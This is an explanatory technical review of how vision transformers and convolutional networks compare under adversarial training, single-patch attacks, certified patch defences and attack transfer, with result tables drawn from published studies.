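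Bai's group then trained both networks on attacked images, using a single PGD step with a perturbation budget of 4/255. DeiT-S reached 35.5 per cent robust accuracy, and ResNet-50 reached 26.4 per cent.

But the networks also had different activation functions. An activation function is a simple operation between layers that changes each unit's output. ResNets normally use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and transformers use GELU, a smoother version:

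ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

GELU(z) = z × Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. As z goes from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of GELU rises from 0.42 to 0.58. Adversarial training uses these slopes twice, to find the attack and to update the weights, and sudden jumps make both steps less reliable.

| | Clean images | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
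|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 38.7% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 44.0% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.5% | 44.0% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

Changing this one function raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy by nine points. It then differed from DeiT-S by 0.01 points, or five images in 50,000. Attention therefore can't explain the transformer's original lead.

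### Keeping the training from collapsing

The two networks could not be trained in exactly the same way. DeiT-S normally trains on heavily altered images, including distorted photographs and blends of two pictures. When Bai and colleagues also attacked these images, training collapsed, and DeiT-S scored about 4 per cent under five-step PGD. Gradually increasing the strength of the alterations over the first ten training passes raised this to 44 per cent.

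Bai's group also trained DeiT-S with the CNN recipe, which uses SGD instead of AdamW and no heavy alterations to the training images. Training was stable, but accuracy fell by 6.6 points on clean images and 8.4 points under 100-step PGD. Without those alterations, a ViT easily memorises its training set. SGD also applies the same learning rate to every weight, while AdamW adjusts the step for each one. That matters for attention layers because their gradients differ greatly in size.

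ResNet-50 did no better with the transformer recipe. Its adversarial training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with heavy alterations. Bai's comparison is fairer because it gave each network a suitable optimiser and alterations, whereas an identical recipe would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, made the start of training easier in a different way, by steadily increasing the perturbation budget over the first 20 passes. They also left out the heavy alterations. To limit memorising, they made weight decay, a penalty on large weights, ten times as strong as in the original recipe for XCiT, the hybrid network they studied. They got 41.8 per cent robust accuracy with XCiT-S12, which has 26 million parameters, 44.4 per cent with ConvNeXt-T, a CNN with 29 million parameters, and 37.9 per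 cent with a plain ViT-S.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that they could use heavy alterations from the first pass if they started with a network that already classified ordinary images well. Their ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, also failed to train with heavy alterations when it started from random weights, so the difficulty isn't limited to transformers.

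### What attention learns under attack

The theory in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) suggests why attention might benefit from a gentle start. The paper studies a simplified ViT that shows benign overfitting, meaning it fits its training data almost perfectly, including the noise, and still does well on new data. Researchers had already proved that this can happen in adversarially trained linear models and two-layer networks.

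In Zhang's model, each image consists of a few patches, each a vector of d numbers. One patch contains a signal, μ₊ for one class and μ₋ for the other. The two signals are perpendicular and have the same length, ‖μ‖. The other patches are random noise perpendicular to both signals. The network has one attention layer and a fixed linear layer, and it averages the results over the patches. The attacker can move each patch by a distance of up to τ.

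Let the signal-to-noise ratio be SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If this ratio and the training set are large enough, and several technical conditions hold, adversarial training brings the loss on attacked training images close to zero. The error rate on new images under attack is then at most

exp(−C × d × SNR² × (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

where C is a constant. Setting τ to zero gives the limit for clean images. Suppose that limit is e⁻⁸, or 0.03 per cent. An attacker who can move each patch by half the signal's length multiplies the exponent by (1 − ½)², or a quarter, so the limit rises to e⁻², or 13.5 per cent.

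The size of τ also determines whether attention learns anything. When τ is small, training goes much as it would without an attack, and attention learns to favour the signal patch. When τ exceeds roughly ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of a query's length, the attack cancels the differences that attention would learn from. The attention weights stay nearly equal, so the network averages its patches and works as a linear model. It can still withstand attack, but it learns more slowly and needs more data or a clearer signal. Once τ reaches ‖μ‖, the attacker can erase the signal.

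This fits Debenedetti's success with gradually increasing the attack budget, which might let attention learn before the attack is strong enough to prevent that. But the proof assumes a constant budget, so it doesn't establish this explanation.

Its assumptions are also far from real training. One is that the number of values in a patch exceeds the square of the number of training images, but ImageNet has 1.3 million images and a 16×16 colour patch has only 768 values. Zhang and colleagues report that experiments on artificial data and three collections of small images agree with the theory. Even so, the result gives only upper limits on a simplified network's errors and doesn't show whether a CNN would make more or fewer.

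### A convolutional stem

Singh and colleagues tested how much a network's first layers matter. A ViT normally uses a linear operation to turn patches into tokens. They replaced it with a convolutional stem of four 3 × 3 layers, each of which halves the width of the grid, taking it from 224 to 14. There are still 14 × 14 tokens, but each is now computed from a square 31 pixels wide that overlaps those of neighbouring tokens. The stem makes the ViT a hybrid network, and for ViT-S it adds about 3 per cent to the parameters and 8 per cent to the computation.

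They gave ConvNeXt a similar two-layer stem. They also tested an isotropic ConvNeXt, which cuts an image into patches and keeps the same grid size throughout, as a ViT does, but uses convolution instead of attention. The table shows robust accuracy as they added each improvement to training.

| | Basic training, 50 passes | Start from an ordinarily trained network | Add heavy alterations | Extend to 300 passes |
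|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T with stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S with stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The isotropic ConvNeXt and ViT-S give the closest comparison of convolution and attention, since they have about 22 million parameters each and the same overall layout. Their scores differ by at most 0.7 points without a stem, but ViT-S scores 0.9 to 2.5 points higher with one. Both score lower than the ordinary ConvNeXt, which shrinks its grid in stages, so layout seems to matter more than the choice between attention and convolution.

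The stem helps ViT-S most, adding 4.1 points after full training. One likely reason is that it makes training easier. Earlier work found that ViTs with such a stem train more stably on ordinary images and depend less on the choice of optimiser, and adversarial training is harder than ordinary training. The overlap may also help by giving each token some context from beyond its own patch. Part of the gain could come from extra pretraining, because Singh's group added the stem to an already trained ViT and trained it on ordinary images for another 100 passes. But the stem also added 2.6 points when every network started from random weights.

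In Shao's tests, however, convolutional layers made ordinarily trained ViTs easier to attack, apparently because the layers picked up fine detail that an attacker could exploit. Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on such detail, which may be why an adversarially trained network can benefit from a convolutional stem without this added vulnerability.

The recipe helped ConvNeXt-T sooner than ViT-S. Heavy alterations immediately added 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-T but 0.1 for ViT-S. Extending training to 300 passes then added 2.1 points for ConvNeXt-T and 4.8 for ViT-S. Comparing the models after only 50 passes would therefore have exaggerated the CNN's advantage.

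### Larger networks and more data

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy found by AutoAttack or any other known attack. It generally excludes defences that use randomness, give zero gradients or run an optimisation for each image, because these can make AutoAttack unreliable. Tailored attacks can still change the ranking. On CIFAR-10, a modification called MeanSparse seemed to raise the leading CNN's robust accuracy from 73.7 to 75.3 per cent under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification lowered it to 73.1 per cent, the figure RobustBench lists.

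For ImageNet, the large transformers and convolutional networks on the list have similar robust accuracy. In 2023 Chang Liu's group trained Swin-L, a transformer, to 59.6 per cent and ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, to 58.5 per cent. Both have almost 200 million parameters. In the next size down, Swin-B reached 56.2 per cent and ConvNeXt-B 55.8 per cent. Singh's ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem then reached 56.3 per cent after training against three-step attacks.

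*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger improvement. ViT-g/14, a model with just over a billion parameters, reached 71.0 per cent after training on ImageNet and about 1.3 billion captioned pictures from the web.

Adversarial training on so many images would take too much computing, because every attack step needs an extra pass through the whole network. Wang and colleagues therefore did most of the training with a weaker attack on images shrunk to 84×84 pixels, then trained briefly with a stronger attack on larger images. The web pictures had no class labels, so the ViT learned to match attacked pictures to their captions, which a separate pre-trained network had turned into vectors. The run took about 12 times as much computing as Liu's Swin-L. They estimate that training entirely at full size with strong attacks would have taken about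 20 times more computing than this run.

| | Architecture | Parameters (millions) | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 1,013 | ImageNet and 1.3 billion web images | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| Swin-L | Transformer with local windows | 197 | ImageNet | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L with stem, tested on larger images | CNN | 198 | ImageNet | 78.2% | 59.4% |
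| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 198 | ImageNet | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| ViT-B with stem | Hybrid | 87 | ImageNet | 76.3% | 54.7% |
| XCiT-L12 | Hybrid | 104 | ImageNet | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 25 | ImageNet | 64.0% | 35.0% |

Another group's Swin-L scores slightly higher, at 59.7 per cent. A system that combines the predictions of a ConvNeXt and a Swin scores 58.5 per cent, and 81.5 per cent on clean images, but unlike the hybrids in the table, it consists of two networks. The ranking may also be out of date, because RobustBench's list of downloadable ImageNet models doesn't include ViT-g and its newest entries date from September 2024.

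All these scores depend on the budget. A ConvNeXt-B with a stem, trained at 4/255, classified 66.9 per cent of images correctly when attacked at 2/255, 56.1 per cent at 4/255 and 30.4 per cent at 8/255. Further training at 8/255 raised the last figure only to 33.2 per cent.

### How much depends on architecture

Scores in the table span 36 points from ResNet-50 to ViT-g, and very little of that range comes from changing between a CNN and a transformer. ConvNeXt-L scores 23.5 points higher than ResNet-50, and both are CNNs. Swin-L, a transformer, scores 1.1 points higher than ConvNeXt-L. That is 54 of the 5,000 test images, not much more than chance could produce in a sample of that size. Singh's ConvNeXt-L gained more than that, rising from 57.7 to 59.4 per cent, when it was tested on images 320 pixels wide instead of 224. ViT-g scores 11.4 points higher than Swin-L, but it has five times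 the parameters and was trained on about a thousand times as many images.

The training recipe can change a single architecture's score by almost 20 points. On ImageNet, different groups report scores from 34.4 to 53.5 per cent for ViT-B and from 38.3 to 56.2 per cent for Swin-B.

Singh's 24 scores for small networks allow a more careful estimate because they cover every combination of six designs and four stages of training. The stage of training accounts for about 76 per cent of the variance in those scores, and the design accounts for 20 per cent. The other 4 per cent arises because some designs gain more than others from a particular stage. Exchanging attention for convolution within the isotropic layout accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance. These shares would change with different designs or recipes, and they leave out the effects of size and data, which the experiment held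 nearly constant.

Wang's group tested the effect of data by training one architecture, ViT-H/14, on three collections. Under 20-step PGD, it scored 54.9 per cent after training on ImageNet, 60.5 with a collection of 13 million images added, and 68.2 with the 1.3 billion web images. The model also trained for longer on the two larger collections. When the group held the length of training fixed for the smaller ViT-L, adding the 13 million images still raised the score by 1.4 points.

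Results on CIFAR-10 are similar. The leading CNN, which learned from 300 million synthetic images, scores 73.7 per cent, while XCiT-L12 scores 57.6. Convolution may not explain this gap, because the ConvNeXt-B that Singh and colleagues trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 is also a CNN and scored only 58.2.

Architecture may still affect how much a network gains from more data. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of network with the same two-stage recipe. On ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B scored 54.2 per cent under 20-step PGD and ViT-B scored 52.5. With larger versions and 400 million web images added, ViT-L scored 62.2 and ConvNeXt-L 58.5. This is the best evidence that transformers gain more at scale, but it comes from one pair of networks at each size. The recipe may have favoured the ViT, because Wang's group designed it mainly for ViTs and it uses small training images. Networks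 such as ConvNeXt keep shrinking their grid, so small images leave them with very few positions in the last layers. Swin couldn't use the recipe at all for this reason.

### Attacks missing from training

Adversarial training protects mainly against the type of attack used in training, and all the networks above were trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Singh and colleagues also tested them with an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75. The ℓ1 measure adds up the sizes of all the changes, so a budget of 75 is just enough to turn 25 black pixels white, because each pixel has three colour values that rise from 0 to 1.

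| | ℓ∞ (used in training) | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Bai's training | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| ViT-S, Bai's training | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ViT-S | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T with stem | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with stem | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.8% |
| ViT-S with stem | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B with stem | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
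| Swin-B, Liu's training | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ViT-B with stem | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

Bai's two networks were practically equal under the attack they were trained against, but the ViT did far better under the other two. Among the larger networks, ViT-B with a stem scored slightly lower than ConvNeXt-B with a stem under ℓ∞ attacks, but 7 to 9 points higher under ℓ2 and ℓ1. The ConvNeXt is therefore the better choice against ℓ∞ attacks alone, though the ViT might be a reasonable choice when the type of attack is unknown.

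Attention doesn't seem to be the main reason. Swin-B also uses attention but did no better than ConvNeXt-B on average under the new attacks. The isotropic ConvNeXt has no attention but came within about a point of ViT-S with a stem under both attacks. The isotropic ConvNeXt and the ViT both use a constant grid of tokens from large patches, which may be what helps.

Singh's ViT-S without a stem was 7 points better than Bai's under ℓ∞ attacks, but about 4 points worse under ℓ2 and 7 points worse under ℓ1. Better training against ℓ∞ attacks had made it less robust to the other two.

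A stem usually restored much of this lost accuracy, but nobody has explained why. The effect of filter size differed between networks. In ConvNeXt-T, narrowing the stem's first filters from 7×7 to 3×3 raised accuracy from 38.8 to 47.8 per cent under ℓ2 and from 18.7 to 27.7 per cent under ℓ1, while ℓ∞ accuracy fell slightly. In ViT-S, however, stems that began with 7×7 filters reached 32 to 33 per cent under ℓ1, compared with 27 per cent for the stem made only of 3×3 filters.

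## Attacks confined to a small patch of the image

Ordinarily trained ViTs are usually easier to fool than CNNs when an attacker can paint anything over one small square of an image, as with a sticker. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared matched networks in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* and found that repainting 0.5% of the image fooled a ViT about twice as often as a CNN. This is probably because a single altered patch can dominate the attention of all the others. But ViTs can also process an image with some patches left out, and one type of defence uses this to guarantee correct answers on more images than it can with CNNs.

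### Damaged patches and attacked patches

Gu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 with the same recipe used for DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny, two ViTs similar in size to the respective ResNets. The networks in each pair had similar accuracy on clean images. The researchers then altered some of each image's 196 patches. In one test, they applied natural corruptions such as noise and blur at the highest standard severity. In the other, they attacked the patches with up to 10,000 gradient steps, letting each pixel in them take any value.

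The table shows the fooling rate, which is the share of images misclassified after the change, counting only images that both networks classified correctly before it.

| | 32 patches corrupted | 96 corrupted | All 196 corrupted | 1 patch attacked | 2 attacked | 4 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.7% | 18.2% | 49.8% | 30.6% | 59.3% | 87.2% |
| DeiT-small | 1.8% | 7.4% | 38.9% | 61.5% | 95.4% | 100% |
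| ResNet-18 | 6.8% | 31.6% | 61.3% | 39.4% | 73.8% | 96.1% |
| DeiT-tiny | 6.4% | 14.6% | 55.9% | 63.3% | 95.8% | 100% |

The ViTs handled corruption better than the convolutional networks did, but they were more vulnerable to attack. Attacking one patch fooled DeiT-small more often than corrupting the whole image did. Attention maps suggest this is because the ViTs gave little weight to corrupted patches but a lot to attacked ones.

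A real sticker would rarely line up with a ViT's grid of patches. When Gu and colleagues placed the attacked square at random, DeiT-small's fooling rate fell from 61.5 to 47.9 per cent, still higher than ResNet-50's.

### How one patch takes over

Suppose that one of a ViT's 197 tokens (196 patches and the classification token) has a score of s with the attacked patch and 0 with the other 196. After softmax, the attacked patch gets a weight of

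eˢ / (eˢ + 196)

When s is 0, the attacked patch's share is 0.5 per cent, the same as every other token's. It rises to 43 per cent when s is 5 and 99 per cent when s is 10. At 99 per cent, the token takes nearly all its new information from the attacked patch. The token keeps its old content, because the network adds the new information to it, but the same thing can happen again in the next layer.

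One patch can draw attention from many tokens at once if their queries point in similar directions. For example, suppose three tokens have the queries (4, 1), (4, 0) and (4, −1). Without the scaling by √d, a key of (0, 0) scores 0 with each query, and a key of (2.5, 0) scores 10 with each. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) found in *Give Me Your Attention* that trained transformers often have this weakness. Their queries form one cluster and their keys another, so an attacker can move a single key towards all the queries together. Training also makes the scores much more sensitive to small changes. The first layer's query and key matrices together can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 0.8 in an untrained ViT-B, compared with 61 in a trained one.

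In a CNN, the patch's influence spreads gradually from each position to its neighbours. With 3×3 filters and a grid that stays the same size, a 16×16 patch in a 224-pixel-wide image affects a square 18 pixels wide after one layer and 36 pixels wide after ten. Shrinking the grid makes the influence spread faster, but it still tends to be strongest near the patch. A CNN's filter weights are also the same for every image, whereas a transformer computes its attention weights from the image, so an attacker can change them.

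The position of the patch matters more for a CNN than for a transformer. A 3×3 filter covers a corner pixel in four positions and a central pixel in nine, and this difference grows with depth. Gu and colleagues found that patches near the centre fooled ResNets most often, even when the object was in a corner. DeiT, a transformer, was about equally vulnerable wherever the patch was placed.

### Aiming at attention

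In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed an attack to exploit this mechanism. It first runs the clean image through the ViT and adds up the attention each patch receives in the fifth layer. It then selects the patch with the highest total and changes its pixels to increase both the classification loss and the attention the patch draws in every layer. When these two goals conflict, the attack drops the part of the attention goal that would lower the classification loss. For CNNs, Fu and colleagues selected the patch where the loss was most sensitive to the pixels.

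The tests used publicly available models and 2,500 ImageNet photographs. When the attack altered one patch and used only the classification loss, accuracy fell from 79.5 to 6.3 per cent for DeiT-S and from 76.2 to 24.0 per cent for ResNet-50. The larger networks had almost equal accuracy under this attack, at 22.1 per cent for DeiT-B and 22.6 per cent for ResNet-152. Adding the attention goal lowered DeiT-B's accuracy to 19.0 per cent.

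Aiming at attention therefore added fairly little. Even a randomly chosen patch, attacked with the classification loss alone, reduced DeiT-S to 7.4 per cent.

Lovisotto's group explains why the extra goal may have done so little. In the example above, raising s from 0 to 0.1 raises the patch's weight only from 0.51 to 0.56 per cent. This gives an attack that follows gradients only a weak signal to keep raising s, although a score of 10 would give the patch almost all the weight. In the ViTs the group measured, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values those weights average. Patch-Fool measures attention after softmax, so it has the same problem.

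Attention-Fool raises a transformer's attention scores before softmax. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a 16×16 pixel patch in the top left corner, an ordinary gradient attack lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 85.0 to 3.1 per cent, and Attention-Fool lowered it to 0.1 per cent. DeiT-B's accuracy fell from 82.0 per cent to 16.8 under the ordinary attack and 13.1 under Attention-Fool. ResNet-50's fell from 80.6 to 49.0 per cent under the ordinary attack.

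The clearest evidence that an attack can work by manipulating attention comes from DETR, a hybrid network that finds objects in photographs. Lovisotto and colleagues put a patch covering less than 0.64 per cent of the image near one corner, and did not count objects that the patch mostly covered. The version of DETR built on ResNet-101 had a detection score of 54.4 out of 100 on clean images. An ordinary attack lowered this to 31.8. An attack designed only to draw attention to the patch in the first transformer layer, without using the network's output, lowered it to 2.1. The effect was much weaker in the version built on ResNet-50, where the attention attack lowered the score to 29.5 and the ordinary one to 34.9.

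### Packing the change together or spreading it out

Testing with the patch in a corner favours CNNs. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved it to the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 49.0 to 31.1 per cent, while the accuracy of ViT-B and DeiT-B hardly changed. Both transformers were still easier to fool than ResNet-50. A version of DeiT-B that takes larger images was more accurate than ResNet-50, at 42.3 per cent, but the patch covered only a third as much of its image.

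Fu and colleagues also limited the total number of pixels an attacker could change and varied how many patches those pixels could come from. One patch contains 0.51 per cent of the image's pixels, so an attacker who can change 0.5 per cent of the image's pixels within a single patch can change nearly the whole patch.

| Pixels changed | Patches allowed | DeiT-S accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
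| 0.05% | 1 | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| 0.05% | All 196 | 68.4% | 49.2% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| 0.5% | 16 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | All 196 | 3.6% | 0.2% |

When the attacker could change 0.5 per cent of the pixels, the ViT was less accurate than the CNN if those pixels were packed into a few patches, but more accurate if they could be anywhere. With only 0.05 per cent, the CNN was less accurate in both cases. DeiT-S's accuracy rose from 1.4 to 3.6 per cent when the attacker could use all 196 patches rather than only 16. That attacker could still have chosen to use only 16, so the search missed better attacks and these accuracies are not the lowest possible.

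Which network is easier to fool also depends on how much the attack can change each pixel. When Fu and colleagues attacked one patch with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, DeiT-S kept 66.8 per cent accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.2 per cent. At 128/255, ResNet-50 did better, keeping 24.6 per cent while DeiT-S kept 14.5 per cent. Gu and colleagues found the transformer more vulnerable even at about 8/255, where they fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2 per cent of images and ResNet-18 on 2.9 per cent. Their ResNets had been trained with the ViT recipe, whereas Fu's had ordinary ResNet training and were attacked on their most sensitive patch. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

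Adversarial training against small pixel changes helped both architectures and nearly closed the gap between them when Patch-Fool attacked a single patch. DeiT-Ti's accuracy rose from 4.0 to 22.5 per cent, and ResNet-18's from 12.7 to 23.5 per cent. With two patches attacked, DeiT-Ti still did worse, at 6.3 per cent compared with 11.6 per cent for ResNet-18.

### Whether attention is the cause

Gu and colleagues tested other designs to separate the effect of attention from that of cutting images into patches. MLP-Mixer uses the same patches as a ViT but combines them with fixed weights. Attacking one patch fooled it on 31.4 per cent of images, about the same rate as for ResNet-50. Swin, which limits attention to small windows, was also about as robust as the CNNs, while LeViT, a hybrid, came between the CNNs and the ViTs.

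They also made attention less concentrated by dividing every score by a number T greater than 1 before softmax. In the earlier example, T = 2 cuts the patch's score from 10 to 5 and its weight from 99 to 43 per cent. This made DeiT harder to fool while only slightly reducing its accuracy on unaltered images.

These results suggest that global attention is a major cause, but Gu's group used an attack that doesn't target attention. A stronger attack might simply push the score higher against the smoothed network, and Swin might be easier to fool with an attack designed for its windows. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) adapts patch attacks to deformable attention, in which each token selects only a few positions to attend to. One patch diverts those selections towards a second patch, which causes the errors.

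Other design choices can matter as much. Gu's group trained ResNet-18, which has no attention, on CIFAR-10 using weight standardisation, which rescales the filters. Attacking one patch fooled the network 51.3 per cent of the time. When they also changed how the network normalises values between layers, the rate rose to 71.1 per cent.

### Guaranteeing the answer by a vote

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses ViTs to defend against patch attacks. The method hides all of an image except a vertical strip 19 pixels wide and classifies the image from that strip alone. It repeats this for all 224 positions of the strip and outputs the class predicted most often.

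A patch can affect only the strips it touches. If the patch is m pixels wide and the strip b pixels wide, it touches at most

Δ = m + b − 1

strips. A 32×32 patch, about 2 per cent of the image, touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50. In the worst case the attacker moves all 50 votes from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 100. The answer is therefore certain to stay the same if the winner leads by more than 2Δ, or 100 votes. For example, a vote of 150 to 40 could become 100 to 90 at worst, but 140 to 45 could become 90 to 95.

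Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the vote is correct and the lead is too large for any patch of the given size to overturn. Unlike robust accuracy, it is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack with a patch of that size.

| Network casting the votes | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy, 2% patch | Time for 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
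| ViT-S | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 s |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 s |
| ViT-B | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |
| ViT-B, every tenth strip | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 s |

The ViTs are faster because they can drop every token that is completely hidden, while a CNN has to process the hidden pixels too. A strip usually touches only two of the 14 columns of patches, so 28 of the 196 patch tokens remain. The ViTs were also better at recognising objects from one strip, perhaps because their attention can focus directly on the visible part.

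The vote also blocks the mechanism that Patch-Fool exploits. Each strip is classified separately, so an attacked patch can't draw attention from tokens in strips it doesn't touch. Tokens can still attend to others in the same strip, but no longer to the whole image.

Part of the ViTs' lead may come from the experimental setup. Salman and colleagues started from publicly available models that had been trained differently, and in this comparison they used 19-pixel strips for both architectures. They found that ResNet-50 does best when trained on wider strips, while ViT-S is less sensitive to the strip width used in training.

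Later defences improved the figures. *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (2022) reports 78.6 per cent clean accuracy and 41.7 per cent certified accuracy against a 2 per cent patch, with attention restricted to separate bands of the image. *PatchCleanser* (2021) works with any classifier. It hides one part of the image at a time, using enough positions that at least one mask must cover the patch, and applies a second mask when the classifier's answers disagree. If the classifier is right under every pair of masks, no single patch of the assumed size can change the final answer. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser achieves 83.9 per cent clean accuracy and 62.1 per cent certified accuracy against a 2 per cent patch.

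PatchCleanser is slow because the number of mask pairs grows with the square of the number of masks. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one round of overlapping masks instead, so its work grows only linearly with the number of masks. It reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

ViTs remain a common choice for certified defences, including in *MRCert* (2026), but whether they outperform ResNets depends on the defence. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compares defences that guarantee either a correct answer or a warning. Against a patch covering 2 per cent of the image on ImageNet, one older method certified 45.5 per cent of images with a ViT and 57.8 per cent with a ResNet. Three others certified 64.9 per cent with the ViT and 55.9 per cent with the ResNet. The study's own method, HiCert, certified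 70.1 per cent with the ViT and 73.6 per cent with the ResNet.

Other defences offer no guarantee. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), for example, isolates suspicious tokens and transforms them at random. Salman and colleagues note that adaptive attacks broke several earlier patch defences that also lacked guarantees.

### Printed patches and robots

Most of the attacks on classifiers described above compute a new patch for each image and place it at an exact position. Someone with a printed sticker can't do that. Gu and colleagues found that shifting a finished patch by one pixel reduced its fooling rate on DeiT-small to about 0.3 per cent. Shifting it by 16 pixels, so that it lined up with the next patch in the model's grid, reduced the rate to 8.4 per cent. The adversarial patches also hardly worked on other images. A practical attack therefore needs a patch trained to work across many scenes and positions.

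A patch also has to suit the model it attacks. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested a ready-made set of patches, which fooled SqueezeNet, a small CNN, 58 per cent of the time but ViT-B/16 only 0.7 per cent of the time. Those patches had not been tailored to the ViT, so the result doesn't contradict Patch-Fool's success.

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, trained patches to stop four versions of ViT-B/16 from recognising people. They adapted a method that was designed to attack CNN-based detectors and simulates creases in clothing. The patches succeeded on 40.0 to 99.97 per cent of images, depending on the network. All four networks had the same basic architecture, so the wide range probably reflects their earlier training. But the patches covered 30 to 60 per cent of each image, so they may have worked partly by hiding the person. The test was also digital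 and did not include a CNN for comparison.

Recent physical attacks often target robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduces patches that disrupt how such a model matches what it sees to its instructions. The patches substantially increased failures in LIBERO, a simulated test of robot tasks. The method doesn't require knowing the model's architecture, so it needn't exploit attention as Patch-Fool does.

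*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's attention maps to decide where to put a patch. The attacker sees only the beginning of a robot's task and leaves the patch unchanged after placing it. The attack significantly reduced task success in simulation and on real robots.

Other patches are designed to give the attacker more control or to work more widely. The patches in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) look natural and push a robot towards an action the attacker has chosen, even when the attacker can see only the model's outputs. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) trains one patch to work across different scenes and models. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) tested a reusable patch on five robot control models in four sets of tasks, and found that it also worked on models whose internals its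 makers could not access. These experiments were not designed to compare architectures, so they don't show whether an equally capable robot with a convolutional vision system would be harder to mislead.

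## Whether an attack made for one architecture works on the other

In 2021, small pixel changes made to fool a CNN usually failed to fool a ViT. This suggested that a system using both architectures could be safer than either alone. The combination does help against attackers who can't see inside the networks. But attackers who know both networks can usually find a change that fools both, and newer attacks transfer between architectures far more easily.

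### Transfer rates in 2021

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) compares ViTs, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer (BiT) networks. BiTs are CNNs that, like these ViTs, are first trained on a larger collection of images.

No family withstood direct attack, as in other researchers' white-box tests at large budgets. Two of the six attacks reduced every network to zero accuracy, with budgets of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet. FGSM was again misleading. On CIFAR-10, it left the larger BiT with 85.2 per cent accuracy, the largest ViT with 56.3 per cent and ResNet-56 with 23.0 per cent.

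To measure transfer, Mahmood's team took 1,000 images that two networks both classified correctly, attacked them using the first network and counted how many the second misclassified. They tried three attacks on each pair and kept the highest misclassification rate. The momentum iterative method (MIM) generally transferred best. It resembles PGD but carries part of the direction of earlier steps into each new one. The table averages these rates over all pairs of different networks in each combination of families.

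| Attack made on | ViT, CIFAR-10 | BiT, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ViT, ImageNet | BiT, ImageNet | ResNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 56% | 52% | 19% | 59% | 33% | 37% |
| BiT (CNN) | 9% | 64% | 8% | 10% | 26% | 18% |
| ResNet (CNN) | 8% | 17% | 85% | 24% | 40% | 88% |

Attacks made for CNNs rarely fooled ViTs, while those made for ViTs fooled CNNs more often. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports the same imbalance between ViT-B/16 and Inception-v3, a CNN.

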